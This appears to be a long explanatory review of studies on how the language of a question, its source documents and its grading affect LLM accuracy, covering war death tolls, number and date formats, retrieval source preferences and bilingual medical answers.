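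On average, GPT-3.5 overstated the deaths from the Israeli strikes in both Hebrew and Arabic. Its figures were higher than UCDP's, which matched the tolls the researchers found in Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes. The lower Hebrew figures were probably closer to the recorded tolls than the Arabic ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that GPT-3.5 could not connect a strike with its own death toll and instead gave numbers from deadlier, better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole conflict. Such attacks probably get more coverage in the language of the people they hit. For the Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one Turkish news report that gave a death toll, which may explain the evasive answers.

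The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the gap. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, and Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, yet the results went in the same direction in both conflicts. Translation is harder to rule out, because GPT-3.5 translated the questions itself and the study used one wording for each strike.

A small rerun with GPT-4, on ten strikes per conflict, also produced higher figures in the languages of the groups hit by the strikes, though GPT-4 gave exact numbers less often. Nobody seems to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest newer studies measure other things. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested whom models credit in historical disputes, using questions in 12 languages. Models were more likely to name a claimant when the question was in the language associated with that person. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026)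 compared three AI applications' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. The answers were less accurate in Ukrainian than in English or Russian, and even the best results matched the researchers' reference answers only about half the time. Language evidently still affects answers about contested history, but these studies don't show whether it still changes the death tolls in those answers by a third.

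### Disputed and settled figures

A state's founding year usually has one accepted value. When GPT-4o gave different founding dates for the Bahmani Sultanate in English and Marathi, at least one had to be wrong. But two different death tolls for an attack can both have a credible source, because the attackers have reasons to understate the toll, the other side has reasons to overstate it, and reporters may be unable to reach the place.

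Because accounts of an event can differ, UCDP stores a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each one. Suppose the estimates for a strike are 9, 12 and 20, and a model answers 10 in one language and 19 in another. Scoring against the best estimate gives the second answer an error of 58%, even though it is within the range. A fairer test would check whether each answer falls within the range, whether answers in one language tend toward one end of it, and whether they mention that accounts differ.

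According to *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), UCDP has only one trusted estimate for 76% of its 293,658 events and enters that number as the low, best and high figure. The three figures match in these cases because sources are lacking, not because the toll is certain.

Whether a model reports a dispute depends partly on its instructions. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) tested a model on conflicting claims from Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia about the Night Attack at Târgoviște, a battle between Wallachia and the Ottomans in 1462. When asked simply for a summary, the model often adopted one side's version, and it scored 0.60 out of 1 for preserving the conflict. It scored 1.00 with each of three more specific prompts. The test covered only one event, so it is weak evidence about disputes in general, but it suggests that when a model gives a single confident death toll, the prompt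 may be part of the reason, along with the model's training.

### Wrong facts, wrong conversions and misread formats

Airstrike tolls are mostly small whole numbers, which look much the same in any language. A model can write larger figures incorrectly even when it has learned the right value. For example, an invented city's population of 1,250,000 is 125万 in Chinese, where 万 (*wàn*) means 10,000. In India it is 12.5 lakh or 12,50,000, and in German it is 1,25 Millionen or 1.250.000.

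| Answer | Value it states | Compared with 1,250,000 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "950,000" in English | 950,000 | 24% too low | Wrong fact |
| "1250万" in Chinese | 12,500,000 | 10 times too high | Wrong conversion from millions |
| "1.25 lakh" in Hindi | 125,000 | 10 times too low | The unit changed but the number did not |
| "1.250 Millionen" in German | 1,250,000,000 | 1,000 times too high | English decimal point left in place |
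| "1.250.000" in German | 1,250,000 | Correct | A grading program may still read it as 1.25 |

An error by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 suggests a problem with conversion or format, but doesn't prove it. A better check is to ask for the same figure in another form in the same language. If a model asked in Chinese correctly answers 1,250,000 when limited to digits, but answers 1250万 (12,500,000) when it has to use 万, it has the fact but gets the conversion wrong.

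### Currencies, weights and distances

*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on countries' GDP per capita in 112 currencies, food prices by ten units of weight, and distances between cities in ten units of length. Most prompts were in English, so that only the unit changed. A model's score is 100 minus its average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%.

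When the prompt did not specify a currency, the models gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time. They were also most accurate in dollars. The largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, scored an average of 75 in dollars and about 21 in other currencies, a drop of 72%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on prices per kilogram and 29 on prices per pound.

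The large models' errors came mainly from converting currencies. When the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning first, they usually started from the dollar figure and converted it, and their scores in other currencies rose to the level of their direct answers in dollars. This increased the cost of an answer by about 300%. Small models remained 44% below their dollar scores even when they explained their reasoning. The prompts without reasoning allowed only the answer, so the low scores they produced probably exaggerate the problem for newer models that reason by default.

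A smaller test asked questions in the language that matched the unit. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 points lower for GDP in lira than in dollars when asked in Turkish, and 38 points lower in won than in dollars when asked in Korean, so asking in the local language did not make answers in the local currency reliable. The drops were even larger, at 74 to 90 points, for distances between cities in the Japanese *ken*, but few people would use this traditional unit of about 1.8 meters for such distances. These comparisons are between units within one language, so they don't isolate the effect of language. That would require comparing the accuracy of dollar figures in Turkish and in English.

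### Numbers in translation

In translation tests, the source sentence contains the figure, so the model doesn't need to have learned the fact. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested nine models on Chinese and English business text. The models translated about 99% of decimals correctly in both directions. Large units such as "million" and 万 were the hardest type, with averages of 82% correct into Chinese and 78% into English. The average into English rises to 86% without one older model, which got only 11% right.

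One Chinese sentence gave a company's revenue as 1000亿 dollars. The unit 亿 (*yì*) is 100 million, so the revenue was $100 billion, but Llama 3.1 8B translated it as $10 billion. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B translated the revenue correctly but turned assets of $350 billion into $3.5 trillion. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) describes the same difficulty in earlier translation systems, which needed arithmetic as well as vocabulary to turn "10.01 million" into 1001万. For large units, Tang and colleagues got the best results by having ordinary software recalculate the numbers after the model translated the sentence.

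English and German swap the roles of points and commas in numbers, so if a model leaves the English number 123.456 unchanged in a German text, readers will take it for 123,456. In August 2026, *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested whether five small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, adapted numbers, dates and times correctly. The test sentences came from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary. Each item could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. The table shows the percentage of points earned by the best model and by one trained specifically for translation, when each was simply asked to translate.

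| Type | Qwen3 4B, into German | Qwen3 4B, into English | TowerInstruct 7B, into German | TowerInstruct 7B, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 92 | 88 | 74 | 67 |
| Dates | 81 | 64 | 59 | 27 |
| Times | 73 | 75 | 21 | 46 |

Some errors changed the meaning, as when *14 Uhr* (2:00 pm) became 2:30 pm or some dates lost the day. The scoring also penalized differences that would hardly bother a reader. A model that wrote out "17/02/2014" in words got no points for either value or format, although the date was correct. The percentages therefore overstate how often a reader would get the wrong figure.

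Including the formatting rules in the prompt raised the five models' average from 50.3% to 53.3%. Kaye calls this significant, but the p-value of 0.011 is above the study's own threshold of 0.0083. When the prompts also specified British English or German as used in Germany, the gain was four points and met the threshold. Correcting the numbers afterwards, which had worked best for Chinese, did worst here, partly because two of the models often repeated an example from the prompt instead of extracting the numbers. The study tested only small models and one pair of languages, so it can't show how the leading chatbots would do.

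In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested models that included larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on the same 336 sums in six number formats. Most of the large models coped fairly well if they could answer in any format. If the answer had to match the format of the question, they did worst with the German style, which uses a decimal comma and points between thousands. The formats also included the Indian style, as in 9,22,436.38. Two worked examples in the prompt raised performance by 20% to 60%, so the models could often do the sum but had trouble writing the result. Digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, were a bigger obstacle. They reduced accuracy by 66% to 87% on average when the rest of the prompt was in English, and by less when the whole prompt was in a language that uses the script.

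Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 750 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages, with four date formats per language, including Islamic and Chinese lunar dates. GPT-4o answered 70% correctly in German, 54% in English and 52% in Hausa. One possible reason for the surprisingly low English score is that a quarter of the English questions put the day before the month, so July 3 appears as 03/07, which Americans read as March 7. Gemma 3 4B scored 64% in both English and German and 46% in Hausa. The date formats differ between languages, so these averages combine the effects of language and calendar.

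### When the grader misreads the number

The clearest evidence about format errors concerns grading programs. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reexamined MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 at first got 97.6% right in English and 80.0% in French, a large gap for a high-resource language. The grading program used English punctuation rules, so it read the French answer "2.000", meaning 2,000, as 2. Fixing this raised the French score by about ten points. Correcting the questions, some of which had translation errors, added another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

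Corrections raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45% to 91%, mainly because the original program could not read Bengali digits. After the corrections, the gap between the best and worst of the 11 languages was at most two points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question supplies all the numbers, these models calculate about equally well in every language tested, at least at school level. The test did not measure whether they recall figures such as a population or a dose equally well across languages.

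*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its scoring program read the Greek number 114.200 (114,200 in English) as 114.2. The program wrongly failed five correct answers out of 1,100, too few to change the results. It also read 3,5 (3.5 in English) as 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. Numbers need to be checked separately because general quality scores can barely reflect errors in them. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a change to the prompt reduced misplaced Hindi digits in code, equations and web addresses from 1,012 to 607, but the average translation score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

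*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a more careful program that applies each language's own rules for commas and points and converts Devanagari and Arabic digits. It still skips numbers written as words, so it would miss a correct figure that is spelled out.

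## Experiments that control which sources the model reads

When a chatbot with web search gives a wrong answer, it is rarely clear whether the search or the model caused the error. Researchers can separate the two by skipping the search and putting documents they chose into the prompt. They then change only the language of the question, or only the language of a document, and compare the answers.

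The search stage can skew an answer towards sources in one language before the model reads anything. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested eight programs that rank documents by how close their meaning is to that of a question. The documents were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and on average 68% of the ten highest-ranked ones were in the language of the question. A model that used all ten equally would still get most of its information from sources in that language. Audits of public chatbots include this effect because the chatbots use live search results in each language, but experiments that supply the documents remove it.

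A model given documents can still answer from memory, so if it learned a fact in training, a correct answer doesn't show that it read the documents. To address this, researchers ask about invented facts or facts from after the model's knowledge cut-off, or they also ask each question without any documents.

### A correct passage in another language

The simplest test gives the model one passage that contains the answer and varies the passage's language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) reports this test for four small open models on three question sets that together cover 48 languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of the sets, MKQA, which has the same questions in 24 languages. Correct answers in the wrong language are counted as correct. The misleading passages are on the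 right topic but don't contain the answer.

| Passages in the prompt | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| One correct, in the question's language | 73.6 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 70.6 |
| One correct, in another language | 71.1 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| The same, plus three misleading ones in the question's language | 47.0 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
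| The same, plus three misleading ones in other languages | 47.7 | 38.9 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| Three correct, in other languages | 77.7 | 65.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |

A correct passage in another language helped almost as much as one in the question's language, and three such passages helped more. Misleading passages lowered scores by 9 to 24 points, but their language made a difference of about four points at most.

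The models had more trouble writing the answer, often giving it in the language of the passage even though the prompt told them which language to use. This problem disappeared on a multiple-choice set, where they only had to write a letter. Aya Expanse, for example, scored 55.0% whether the correct passage was in the question's language or another one. Speakers of low-resource languages are most at risk of getting answers in the wrong language, because the model more often has to rely on pages in other languages. For 88% of the MKQA questions in Khmer, Qi and colleagues found correct passages only in other languages.

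In MKQA, the passages in different languages are different texts, so some may explain the answer better than others. The third question set, XQuAD, avoids this by using the same passage translated into 12 languages. On XQuAD, the models did noticeably better with a passage in the question's language, even when answers in the wrong language counted as correct. But the grading software required an exact match, and when the researchers read the errors, they found that many were synonyms or different spellings of a name, so the real gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

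### Missing facts and conflicting facts

Real pages in two languages rarely contain the same information. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called WALDO from the differences between Wikipedia editions. They looked for facts that editors had added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali articles since 2020 but that were still missing from the English article on the same subject. A language model then wrote a question about each fact in both languages, which produced 11,888 pairs of questions and answers.

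Each question comes in two versions. For a *knowledge gap*, the model being tested gets the two articles unchanged, so only the non-English one contains the answer. For a *knowledge conflict*, a language model first rewrites the English article to include a plausible but different version of the fact. The model being tested gets both articles in random order, and the researchers ask the same question once in English and once in the other language.

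The team tested eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.5. They tested each model only on facts that dated from after its knowledge cut-off and that it got wrong in both languages without the articles. This left 968 questions for GPT-5.5 and 5,129 for the older GPT-4o. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-5.5 gave the fact from the non-English article.

| Language of the other article | Gap, asked in that language | Gap, asked in English | Conflict, asked in that language | Conflict, asked in English |
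|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100.0 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 99.3 | 99.3 | 87.5 | 23.9 |
| Japanese | 98.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 25.0 |
| Korean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 17.0 |
| Bengali | 95.6 | 99.3 | 88.5 | 19.8 |

When the English article merely lacked the fact, GPT-5.5 found it in the other article whatever the language of the question. The other large models generally did too, although GPT-4o was 11 points worse at finding facts in Chinese articles when asked in English. The three small open models found the fact 12 to 18 points less often, on average, when asked in English.

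When the articles disagreed, all eight models mostly gave answers that matched the article in the language of the question. On average across the models, the share of answers that matched the non-English article was 55.7 percentage points higher when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

In one conflict, the Korean article reports that labor productivity and income in the former East Germany reached 85% of the West German level over 30 years, while the rewritten English article puts the figure at 72%. A model that relies on the article in the question's language will answer 85% in Korean and 72% in English. Both answers would pass a citation check because each matches the article it cites. Numbers and dates made up 38% of the altered facts. Conflicts like this can lead a chatbot to give different figures in two languages even when it reads its sources correctly.

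The study has no same-language baseline, but chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps this large. Random variation would switch answers in both directions and leave the two percentages about equal. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The models still followed the language of the question when the original fact was in the English article and the altered one was in the other article. The gap almost vanished for most models when both articles contained the same fact. The gap didn't depend consistently on the length or order of the articles, or on whether the topic was local to the language.

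The instructions may have made the preference look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. They asked for a one-sentence answer citing the single most relevant article, which left little room to mention that the articles disagreed. The researchers also ran the models without extended reasoning where they could. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* used more specific prompts to get a model to preserve a dispute between two Wikipedia editions, and some chatbots may already have such instructions.

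Conflicts between real pages also come with clues that two Wikipedia articles lack, such as a newer date, a medicines agency as the source, or several pages that agree against one. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Ki and colleagues added four pages from a web search, two in each language. GPT-5.5 still gave the fact from the non-English article 85% of the time when asked in that language and 17% when asked in English. The test didn't vary how trustworthy the pages were, so it can't show whether models would follow a poor page in the question's language over a much better one in English.

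The team then tried to remove the preference from the three small models. Switching off eight of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the text it draws on, lowered the gap by only about five points, from around 60. Training small add-on sets of weights brought it below two points. But the training relied on knowing the right answers. A model could have learned to follow the non-English article or to recognize the altered sentences, and neither would help when two real pages disagree.

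### General questions and specific ones

Sharma and colleagues had found a similar pattern with older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. So that the models couldn't answer from memory, they invented a festival and a war and wrote two versions of each. In one version of the festival story, a planet is full of minions, and in the other it is full of wonders. The two versions of the war take opposite sides. The researchers translated the documents with Google Translate and gave each model the two versions in different languages.

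They then translated the answers into English and used software to determine which document each one resembled more. Overall, 42% of answers came from the document in the question's language and 30% from a document in another language. Another 9% combined the two, and 20% matched neither. The table shows how the first two percentages varied with the type of question.

| Question | From the document in the question's language | From a document in another language |
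|---|---|---|
| General question about the festival | 57 | 25 |
| Fact on which the documents disagree | 35 | 12 |
| Fact that only one document contains | 41 | 40 |
| Choice between two stated answers | 29 | 28 |
| Neutral question about the war | 45 | 34 |
| Question that assumes one side's view of the war | 43 | 36 |

As in WALDO, the models favored the document in the question's language when the documents disagreed, but when only one document had the answer, they used it about as often whichever language it was in. The preference also disappeared when the question named both possible answers, as in "Which year did the festival start, 114 or 32?" A user who knows about a disagreement can therefore get a more balanced answer by naming both answers in the question, but most users don't know about it when they ask.

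WALDO's questions ask directly for the fact that one article lacks, which directs the model to look for it in the other. A request to "tell me everything" doesn't point to any particular fact, and with such requests the models drew on the document in the question's language more than twice as often. Suppose that only the English page in the invented painkiller example has the warning about liver disease. A model that reads both pages would probably find the warning if someone asked in Turkish about taking the drug with liver disease, but it could still leave it out of a general answer about the dose. This evidence comes from six general questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so the test needs repeating with current models.

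### Which document the model cites

A model may cite English pages more often because it favors English or because the English pages are better. Counting citations can't separate these explanations. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, therefore kept the content of the documents the same and changed only the language of one of them. (Dayeon Ki is the lead author of both this study and WALDO.)

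The researchers started with 270 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, such as how fingerprint unlocking works on phones. Each question came with a few relevant English documents that people had found with a search engine. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question and cited one document for each sentence.

Since o3 could have cited the wrong document, the researchers checked every citation in two ways. Three other language models each chose the document that best supported the sentence, and at least two had to choose the one that o3 had cited. A separate program then checked that the document's text implied the sentence. This left 792 sentences with a known correct citation. People also rated from 1 to 5 how well the cited document supported each of 60 sentences. The average was 4.15 for sentences that had passed both checks and 2.49 for those that had failed.

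The test is a fill-in-the-blank task. Suppose the second of four documents supports a sentence about fingerprint sensors. The model gets the question, the four documents, and the sentence followed by an opening bracket. The correct next token is "2". The researchers run this once with all the documents in English and again with only the second one translated into Bengali. If the model writes "2" the first time and "3" the second, the translation must have caused the change, because everything else stayed the same.

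They repeated this with six open models and eight languages. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models chose the correct document when the question and the other documents were in English.

| Language of the correct document | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9 | 86.2 | 83.0 | 60.0 |
| French | 77.4 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 48.5 |
| Chinese | 74.1 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 46.3 |
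| Bengali | 68.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 27.2 |
| Swahili | 67.3 | 74.0 | 54.7 | 22.4 |

All six models did best when the correct document was in English. On average, accuracy fell by about 8 points when it was in Spanish and by 24 when it was in Swahili. The drop was usually largest when the document was in the middle of the prompt, where models tend to overlook information anyway.

Some of the drop may come from the translations, which were made with Google Translate. When Ki and colleagues used another translation system that was particularly poor in Arabic, Llama 3.3's accuracy with Arabic documents fell from 67% to 21%. Translation quality clearly matters, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern. Google's Bengali translations had one of the better quality scores, yet Bengali had the second-largest average drop.

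The researchers also tested whether language could outweigh relevance, using 231 other questions that each had one relevant and one irrelevant document. When both were in English, Llama 3.3 cited the relevant one 97.4% of the time. When the relevant document was in Spanish and the irrelevant one in English, the rate fell to 92.6%. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language, typically by about four points, or nine of the 231 questions. Aya 23 had the largest drop, from 74% to 57%, when the relevant documents were in Swahili, a language it doesn't officially support.

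Most of the models cited the relevant document in the great majority of cases, even when it was in another language. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents and that language seems to have a stronger influence than relevance. The experiment does show that an irrelevant document misleads models a little more often when it is in the question's language than when it is in another language. The models had to choose a citation for a finished sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot would write a sentence based on the irrelevant document.

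### English or the language of the question

Some studies find that models favor English sources, and others find that they favor sources in the language of the question. When the question is in English, both preferences favor the same sources, so the table above can't show which one caused the drops. Only questions in other languages can separate the two.

Ki and colleagues also ran that test with questions and sentences in each of the eight languages. When the other documents were in English, the models were more accurate in 38 of 48 combinations if the correct document was in the question's language rather than in English. In Arabic, for example, Gemma 3 chose correctly 86% of the time when the document was in Arabic and 81% when it was in English. Most of the differences were small, and Llama 3.3 had no clear tendency, but a simple preference for English would have produced higher accuracy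 with English documents. With one relevant and one irrelevant document, accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant one was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question's language, the reverse of the result for English questions.

WALDO found that a newer model, GPT-5.5, also favored sources in the language of the question. When the English and non-English articles disagreed, it cited the one in the question's language for 90% of non-English questions and 80% of English questions. If it also had a general preference for English, the figure for English questions should have been the higher of the two.

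English seems to have an advantage when no document is in the language of the question. In such cases, Sharma and colleagues found that models drew on English documents 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%. A chatbot answering in Turkish from one English and one Hindi page might therefore lean slightly toward the English one, but a Turkish page would probably influence the answer more than either.

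Favoring pages in the question's language can help when they contain the same information as pages in other languages. A Turkish reader can check a Turkish page more easily, and the model may also make better use of it. *MLAIRE* (2026) replaced English passages with passages of the same meaning in the question's language, which made answers more accurate and more likely to be in the right language. The preference does harm when the page in the question's language is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.

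In a complete system, language preferences come from the search as well as the model. Many systems use a *reranker*, a program that re-sorts the search results and passes the best ones to the model. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favored both English and the question's language. With one widely used reranker, about 60% of the candidate documents were in one of these two languages.

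English pages may also rank highly because they are the ones with the answer. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that, for a set of questions translated from English, 73% of the passages needed to answer them were in English Wikipedia and less than 1% were in Korean Wikipedia. Translating the Korean questions into English before searching raised the share of needed passages among the top 50 results from 16% to 25%. A search with no language preference would also return mostly English pages if the answers were there, so this increase does not establish a preference for English.

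Park and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the apparent preference came from such factors, including the size of each Wikipedia and how many questions were about local topics. The remainder measured the search programs' own preference. For Korean questions, the score for English documents fell from 44 to 38, while the score for Korean documents rose slightly to 43. However, the question's language came first for only four of the eight languages tested, and English still came first for French, Italian and Spanish questions. Park and colleagues' conclusion that search programs fundamentally favor the language of the question is therefore too strong. If a chatbot cites mostly English pages when answering a French question, its search program may favor English, or there may be few good French pages on the subject.

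## Medical answers rated by specialists

Clinicians have also run many comparisons. In a typical study, they ask one or more chatbots, in two languages, a few dozen questions that a patient or relative might have. Specialists then score the answers for accuracy and completeness, usually on a scale with three to five levels. They check each answer against a clinical guideline or their own expertise, so they can tell which of two conflicting answers is wrong. The automated comparison of health answers by Schlicht and colleagues could not do this. But the clinicians' studies are small, and most collect only one answer per question in each language.

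### Diabetes advice for Ramadan

Many Muslims with diabetes fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, and they may need to change the dose or timing of their medication to avoid dangerously low blood sugar. For *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) wrote 23 questions about such changes. In March 2026, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot each question in English and Arabic, and repeated this two weeks later. They scored the resulting 276 answers against an international guideline. The table shows the number of answers at the top and bottom of the accuracy scale. The rest were partly consistent with the guideline.

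| Chatbot | Fully consistent, English | Fully consistent, Arabic | Harmful or contradictory, English | Harmful or contradictory, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (46 answers per language) | 32 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Copilot (46) | 38 | 37 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini (46) | 36 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| All (138) | 106 (76.8%) | 107 (77.5%) | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

The bottom category includes any answer that contradicted the guideline, whether or not it was dangerous. On a separate safety scale, 91% of all answers got the top score, so at least a few of these 30 must have got it too.

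Language had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.79), completeness (p = 0.15) or safety (p = 0.064). The accuracy result is weak evidence about harmful advice, because the test was for a general shift along the whole scale. The Arabic answers had almost as many top scores as the English ones, but fewer middle scores and more bottom ones. Their average safety score was slightly higher (2.91 out of 3, against 2.86 in English), so the safety result doesn't suggest that the Arabic answers were less safe.

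A direct comparison of the 11 and 19 bottom scores is also inconclusive. If language made no difference, 30 such answers would still split at least this unevenly nearly one time in five. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer such answers in Arabic to 13 points more. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a rate in Arabic more than twice as high as in English.

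The study was too small to settle the matter. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true rates were 8.0% and 13.8%, a study with 138 answers per language would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80%, a common target, would take about 450 answers per language. (These are approximations that treat the answers as independent, although they come from only 23 questions.)

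The repeated questions give a rough baseline for how much scores vary within one language. When the same chatbot answered the same question in the same language two weeks later, its accuracy score was unchanged 67% of the time. With this mix of scores, two unrelated sets of answers would agree by chance about 62% of the time. Some of the changes may come from chatbot updates or inconsistent scoring. The evaluator also knew which chatbot had written each answer.

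### Rare errors and high averages

A small study can also make a newer model look more consistent across languages than it is. For *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders*, Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita (2025) wrote 57 questions that relatives might ask about someone who remains in a vegetative or minimally conscious state after a brain injury. They asked GPT-4o and o1, a newer model that reasons before it answers, each question once in English and once in Italian. Two of the researchers graded the answers, and the third settled disagreements.

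The only significant difference between the languages was for GPT-4o on the 29 clinical questions, where the English answers were better (p = 0.02). The grades suggest that the newer model, o1, had not closed the gap, although its overall comparison gave a p-value of 0.5.

| Grade (57 answers per column) | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Italian | o1, English | o1, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 45 | 37 | 47 | 45 |
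| Correct but incomplete | 8 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Significant errors, or incorrect | 4 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

Each model gave seven more answers with significant errors in Italian than in English. For o1, the counts were nine in Italian and two in English, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The test of all the grades together showed little of this difference, partly because o1 had fewer incomplete answers in Italian. The significant result for GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from one of six tests on subgroups of questions. A paired test would have made better use of the 57 questions, but Bagnato and colleagues did not use one.

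Some models from 2026 get almost perfect average scores in both English and Chinese. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 36 questions about a disease in which bone in the hip joint dies. Two orthopedic specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both languages.

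The specialists found no seriously unsafe answers, but they found minor safety-related omissions in eight of the 216 English answers and 16 of the 216 Chinese ones. A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in seven. From English to Chinese, the number rose from one to five for both ChatGPT and Claude but fell from one to zero for Gemini. Cao and colleagues warn that there were too few cases to show that the models are equally safe, and the same applies to the two languages.

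The Ramadan, Italian and Chinese results all show more problem answers outside English. None is conclusive alone, and the three teams defined a problem differently, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on averages. If a model answers 90% of questions perfectly in both languages, any dangerous answers are in the other 10%, and the average reveals little about those.

*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which 11 models answered 150 yes-or-no health questions with 95.3% accuracy in English and 93.8% in Chinese. With 1,650 answers per language, a rough 95% interval for the English lead runs from zero to three percentage points, so a large gap on such questions is unlikely. The test could not detect missing warnings, because the questions called for only a yes or no.

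Studies of longer answers have had mixed results. *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between English and Chinese answers from three models. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, almost all the chatbots scored higher overall in English than in German on doses for older patients with reduced kidney function.

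### When individual questions decide the result

Average scores can also be the same in two languages when the scores on individual questions differ greatly. For *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of answers by ChatGPT to questions*, Qiu and Zhou (2024) tested GPT-3.5 in December 2023 on 44 multiple-choice questions about carbon monoxide poisoning from a Chinese exam app. They asked each question ten times in Chinese and ten times in English, and scored the answers with the app's answer key instead of specialist ratings. The model is old, but few medical studies have repeated their questions so often.

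The model was right 61.1% of the time in Chinese and 57% in English. It did better in Chinese on treatment (65% to 49%) and better in English on examination and symptoms (74% to 65%). On 11 of the 44 questions, the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points, with Chinese ahead on six and English on five. On two questions, the model was right all ten times in Chinese and never in English. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, although the translation may have changed the wording in ways that mattered. The language evidently affected many answers, but the effects mostly canceled out in the total.

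In *Performance of ChatGPT in Pediatric Audiology as Rated by Students and Experts*, Ratuszniak, Gos and colleagues (2025) put 20 questions about children's hearing to GPT-3.5 in Polish and English, few enough that a single question can reverse the result. One question was about the yellow and blue certificates that Polish children get after hearing screening. The Polish answer explained them and scored 4.69 out of 5 for correctness. In English, the model replied that it had no specific information and suggested where to look, and this answer scored 1.64.

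Across all 20 questions, the Polish answers scored slightly higher for correctness, but the difference was not significant. Without the question about certificates, the English answers would have scored about 0.1 points higher. Whether that question should be included depends on the purpose of the test. A Polish parent may well ask it, but it is a poor measure of how well the model explains hearing loss in general.

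### What raters know and expect

Raters who read answers in the original languages know which language each one is in, and this may influence their scores. Ratuszniak and colleagues avoided the problem by machine-translating the English answers into Polish. The 20 students and 16 experts who rated them saw two Polish answers to each question and knew only that the team had collected them at different times. They found no significant difference in correctness, but they rated the language of the translated answers higher, at 3.99 against 3.71 for the answers that GPT-3.5 had written in Polish. The translation program may account for that difference. (The paper's text and table give conflicting averages for completeness, so those ratings are of little use.)

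Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, kept the original text and found a much clearer difference. They sent 60 invented messages from orthodontic patients to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Turkish. Three orthodontists in Turkey scored the answers on six qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy, without knowing which model had written them. English answers scored higher on all six, averaging 3.92 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.51 for Turkish answers. For Claude and GPT-4o, the gap in accuracy was 0.44 points.

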